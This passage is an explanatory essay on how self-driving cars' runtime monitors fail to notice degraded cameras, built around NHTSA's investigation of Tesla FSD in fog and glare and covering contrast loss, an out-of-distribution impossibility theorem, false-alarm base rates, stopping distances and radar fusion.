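The harm from a false alarm should also affect the choice. Suppose either slowing down or stopping would prevent 100 units of harm if the alarm is real. If slowing down causes 1 unit of harm, it is worth doing when the chance of a real problem is above 1%. Stopping in a motorway lane might cause 20 units because another car could hit the vehicle from behind, so it is worth doing only above 20%. A monitor can therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping. Schneider and colleagues warn that the uncertainty of learned perception is frequently so high that the car would respond too often, and suggest combining estimates over time or keeping larger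 safety margins.

A Level 4 vehicle can't rely on a driver to take over. Stopping in its lane may be dangerous, but to pull over it must change lanes and check for people on the hard shoulder, which may require the camera that has just failed. Engineers therefore need to test the manoeuvre with each sensor disabled in turn, both by day and in the dark.

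## Why do machines fail to notice that they can no longer cope?

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. Its runtime monitor, which Tesla calls a degradation detection system, is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. The investigation is the best public evidence on how such a monitor fails in ordinary use, although much of the detail is still secret.

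### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that prompted an investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles. Each happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

NHTSA first described the alleged problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. This is a fairer test of a camera-based car, because such a car can't be expected to drive well in thick fog but should hand over to the driver in time.

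NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency must complete this stage before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more. In the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

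A missed condition and a late alert need different remedies. If the monitor never detected the glare, it needs better evidence or better training. If it detected the glare but issued the alert too late, a lower alert threshold might be enough. NHTSA hasn't published how many of the nine incidents involved each fault.

Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to stop using radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. That is a weak claim, because an alert half a second earlier could affect a crash without preventing it. The analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the monitor before and after the update,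 and in March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

To calculate a failure rate from the nine incidents, NHTSA would need to know how far FSD had driven in glare, fog and dust, and how often its warnings had worked in those conditions. When a warning works, there is usually no crash to report. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

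### The request for performance by condition

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Part of the letter comes close to requesting a record of performance by condition. NHTSA asks at what distances FSD can detect and classify an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must answer for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and give the severity where it matters, such as the density of the fog. If Tesla has no measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and why.

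NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD recognises and drives through, which ones make it hand over, and which ones it cannot recognise. For handovers, it asks how long the system takes to recognise the obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide and issue the alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. These times would show which step delays a late warning.

The request that Tesla list the conditions its system cannot recognise is a good one, but Tesla can list only those it has found. A company that had tested thoroughly might therefore submit a longer list than one that had tested little.

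NHTSA's request to Tesla mostly excludes ordinary darkness, because the agency defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear" and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. That definition is reasonable for an inquiry into glare and dust. But Cicchino's crash data showed no benefit from pedestrian braking on unlit roads at night, although those cars had headlights. Even if Tesla answers completely, drivers might not learn how much worse FSD is at night than by day.

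NHTSA's data might not provide a crash rate in fog, because the agency asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

The most useful answers could be about the monitor itself. NHTSA asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it wants to know how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust. It also asks for the threshold for raising an alarm, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Those counts would show how often the monitor works in Tesla's tests, but not how often it would work in conditions the tests left out.

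### Tesla's position

Tesla instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention at all times, as Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to the company. Under these instructions, the driver is the safeguard if the monitor fails.

Tesla's public statements give a different impression. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The company also posted that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA has asked whether these and other statements match what the system can do. A driver who believed Tesla's statements would have little reason to take over when she saw fog ahead, and would be more likely to wait for a warning.

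According to NHTSA, Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. NHTSA has since asked for the test results. Even if the claim is true, the technique would probably help much less in fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla's broader case is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. These figures combine all conditions, so they could conceal a much higher crash rate in poor visibility. For example, if 1% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and it had a major collision there every 250,000 miles, it would still average 5.1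 million miles between collisions overall if it averaged 6.3 million in good visibility. The comparison also favours FSD if drivers tend to switch it off when the weather looks bad.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, driver alerts and false alarms, but not for those on performance by condition and unrecognisable conditions. By early December, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation, and Tesla's answers were not public. They may never be, since Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page earlier in the year were redacted or were requests for redaction.

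According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla's new version of FSD handles speed better in bad weather and monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes. The looser monitoring seems unwise if the driver is the main safeguard.

### The same camera supplies the evidence

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead, so its monitor probably has to use the cameras' own images to detect when they are unreliable. This is difficult in fog, for example, though NHTSA hasn't published the cause of any of the crashes.

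Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky. In even fog with visibility *V*, the contrast left at distance *d* is:

contrast = 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

With 100 metres of visibility, this gives:

| Distance | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 25 metres | 47% |
| 50 metres | 22% |
| 100 metres | 5% |
| 150 metres | 1% |

In fog, a lorry stopped 150 metres ahead is almost invisible, while the road just in front of the car still looks fairly normal. The camera image is nearly the same as one of an empty road in fog, so the detector may report an empty road with high confidence. When the car gets close enough for the lorry to stand out, the monitor has much better evidence that something was wrong, but much less time to act on it. This could explain alerts that came immediately before a crash.

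A monitor can do better by estimating how far the camera can see, for example from the point where the lane markings fade. But some roads have no markings, and a cloud of dust can hide a vehicle while leaving the markings visible.

Glare is easier to detect because it saturates part of the image. But the monitor can't determine whether the white patch hides a vehicle or only more road. If it raises an alarm for every patch, the driver will get one on many sunny evenings. If it raises an alarm only when the detector loses track of a vehicle, it will miss every vehicle that the detector never found.

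Giving the monitor separate software doesn't solve this, because no program can recover what the camera didn't record. Sharing software makes things worse. If a network has learned to treat pale haze as sky, a monitor that uses that network's features may make the same mistake.

A system can also make an error when the image is clear. The two cars that failed to slow for the dummy with reflective strips in IIHS's tests had a clear view of it, as far as anyone knows. A monitor that checks for fog and glare would not have raised an alert, and one that checks for unfamiliar images might not have either, since the road and the dummy looked ordinary. FSD might also have missed some vehicles that were visible in its images. Only the recordings, which NHTSA has requested, could show whether it did.

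### An impossibility result

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several broad settings, no amount of familiar data is enough to teach a system to recognise every unusual input. In those settings, even a company with millions of cars could not solve the problem by collecting more familiar data.

In Fang and colleagues' setup, an algorithm learns only from familiar examples, then has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag inputs from classes absent from the training data. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest error its available rules allow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the setting permits.

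If the setting permits every combination, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. The main difficulty is overlap. For example, say that 2% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones have the same moderate haze. The monitor has to either accept all of these hazy images or flag them all:

| Share of images that are unfamiliar | Errors if it accepts the hazy images | Errors if it flags them |
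|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 10% | 1.5% |

Accepting is better if unfamiliar images are rare, and flagging is better if they are common. But the training images are all familiar and look the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose the better rule, no matter how many it has.

Detection can be impossible to learn even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this when three assumptions hold:

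- For every input, at least one of the available rules flags it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The rules have limited complexity, in the sense that they can't divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way.

A network of fixed size usually has limited complexity, so it can't exactly fit every possible boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Accepting more familiar inputs can therefore mean flagging fewer unfamiliar ones, and the best compromise depends on unfamiliar inputs that the algorithm has never seen.

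An algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in some settings. For example, it can do so when there is one familiar class, a finite number of possible inputs, and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, if the available rules can divide the inputs in essentially any way. The algorithm can then flag everything it hasn't seen, and with enough data it will have seen every familiar input. This helps little with camera images because there are so many possible ones. Even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30.

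Detection is also learnable in a more realistic setting, where the familiar and unfamiliar inputs together fill a known, bounded region without being extremely dense or sparse anywhere in it, and one of the available rules separates them perfectly. The algorithm can then look for a rule that accepts the familiar examples and flags as much of the rest of the region as possible. Detection can be learnable too when there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, as long as for each of them one rule works well against all the unfamiliar inputs that could come with it.

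The theorem concerns new classes, such as an animal shown to a network trained only on vehicles. Fog instead changes how familiar things look, so the theorem doesn't prove that Tesla's monitor had to fail. Engineers can also train the monitor on foggy images, so the restriction to familiar examples no longer applies to fog, though it still applies to conditions that nobody has thought to collect. A maker can't honestly promise to detect any unfamiliar condition from familiar data alone without saying what it assumes those conditions are like.

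I think the result often matters less in practice than the numbers below, because even a monitor that detects most bad conditions can be hard to use.

### Most warnings can be false

Say a car spends 1% of its driving time outside its tested range. Its monitor detects 90% of that time and raises false alarms during 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 minutes:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
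| Outside the tested range | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Inside the tested range | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 minutes of warnings are correct, or about 15%. To make half of the warnings correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without causing the system to miss more bad conditions.

The same monitor will seem more reliable in some places than in others. If a car spends 10% of its time outside the tested range, as it might on a foggy coast, 67% of the warnings are correct. In a desert, where fog is much rarer, a smaller share of them would be correct, and an engineer who tuned the monitor on the coast could be surprised by drivers' complaints.

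A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for some conditions. If Schmidt and colleagues define their measure in the usual way, their results with artificial fog imply that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about half of the images with thick fog and fewer than a tenth of those with thin fog.

Drivers may start to ignore warnings that are mostly false, so a manufacturer has good reason to make warnings rarer or gentler. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. We don't know whether false alarms were the reason. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change, to describe everything it has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether this led to more misses. A quieter alert is sensible if 85% of alerts are false, but it is easier to overlook when the cameras really can't see.

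A monitor can be useful even if most of its warnings are false. With the harms assumed in the earlier comparison, a 15% chance of a real problem justifies slowing down, but not stopping in a motorway lane. Slowing down is better than sounding a chime that the driver has learned to ignore.

### 3.3 seconds

At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, a car covers 100 metres in 3.3 seconds. If visibility is 100 metres and a vehicle has stopped in the lane, the monitor, the driver and the brakes must all act within that time.

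Braking at 6 m/s² from this speed takes 75 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything before the brakes engage. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the stopped vehicle at about 35 mph. If she waited for a warning that came a second later, she would hit it at about 55 mph.

The car therefore has to be going more slowly before the obstacle appears. This table gives the highest speed from which it could stop within the visible distance, assuming the same braking:

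| Visibility | Driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | Warning adds 1 second | Driver takes 10 seconds to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 38 mph | 31 mph | 11 mph |
| 100 metres | 60 mph | 51 mph | 21 mph |
| 200 metres | 91 mph | 81 mph | 39 mph |

The last column uses the ten seconds that Drive Pilot gives its drivers. An FSD driver is supposed to be watching already, so the first two columns should apply to her, but only if she is watching. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of Californian motorway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was on, and nothing shows that visibility was the cause. But a silent yellow alert wouldn't help a sleeping driver at any speed in the table.

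The calculation underestimates the time available if the vehicle ahead is moving. A car that closes on it at 10 metres per second has 10 seconds instead of 3.3. On a wet road, the car may decelerate at much less than 6 m/s² and so need more distance to stop than calculated.

### More sensors and stricter limits

Engineers can give the monitor evidence from a sensor other than the camera. Radar is the obvious choice because fog and glare affect it much less. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar or lidar would have worked in the conditions that blinded Tesla's cameras. This is plausible for radar but less so for lidar, whose laser light also scatters in fog, and Jalopnik gives no measurements for either.

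Musk has defended the change by saying that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He could be right if the two sensors are combined badly. With the miss rates from the earlier example, 30% for the camera and 10% for the radar, a car that brakes only when both sensors detect someone will miss 37% of people, which is worse than either sensor alone. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone will miss only 3%, but it will also brake for nearly all the false reports from both. Engineers can reduce unnecessary hard braking by making the car slow down gently when the sensors disagree and brake hard only on stronger evidence.

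There is little field evidence that radar helps. IIHS's early night tests showed no clear advantage for cars with radar, but those tests were in clear air, which favors cameras. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on vision alone. Its title suggests that radar helps, but its contents aren't public. The best test would be to drive the same cars through fog and low sun with the radar on and off, and count both misses and false braking.

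False braking may be less dangerous than it sounds. On the day of its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 of the company's cars, citing "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is some reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, though not a strong one, because a much more sensitive monitor would cause more false braking than those cars had.

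Conservative limits can also help. If the car in the 10,000-minute example handed over to an alert driver at every warning, it would give up about 6% of its driving time, most of it unnecessarily, but the time it spent driving itself outside the tested range would fall from 1% to 0.1%. That seems worthwhile. If the monitor caught only 8% of the bad conditions, as in thin fog, the time outside the range would fall only to 0.92%, and the car would still give up about 5% of its driving time.

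A car doesn't need its camera to predict some of the conditions in which the camera will fail. It can calculate from a clock and a map when it will be heading into a low sun, and slow down before the glare arrives. It will sometimes slow down unnecessarily under thick cloud, which would annoy its owner, but it wouldn't have to rely on a blinded camera to detect the glare.
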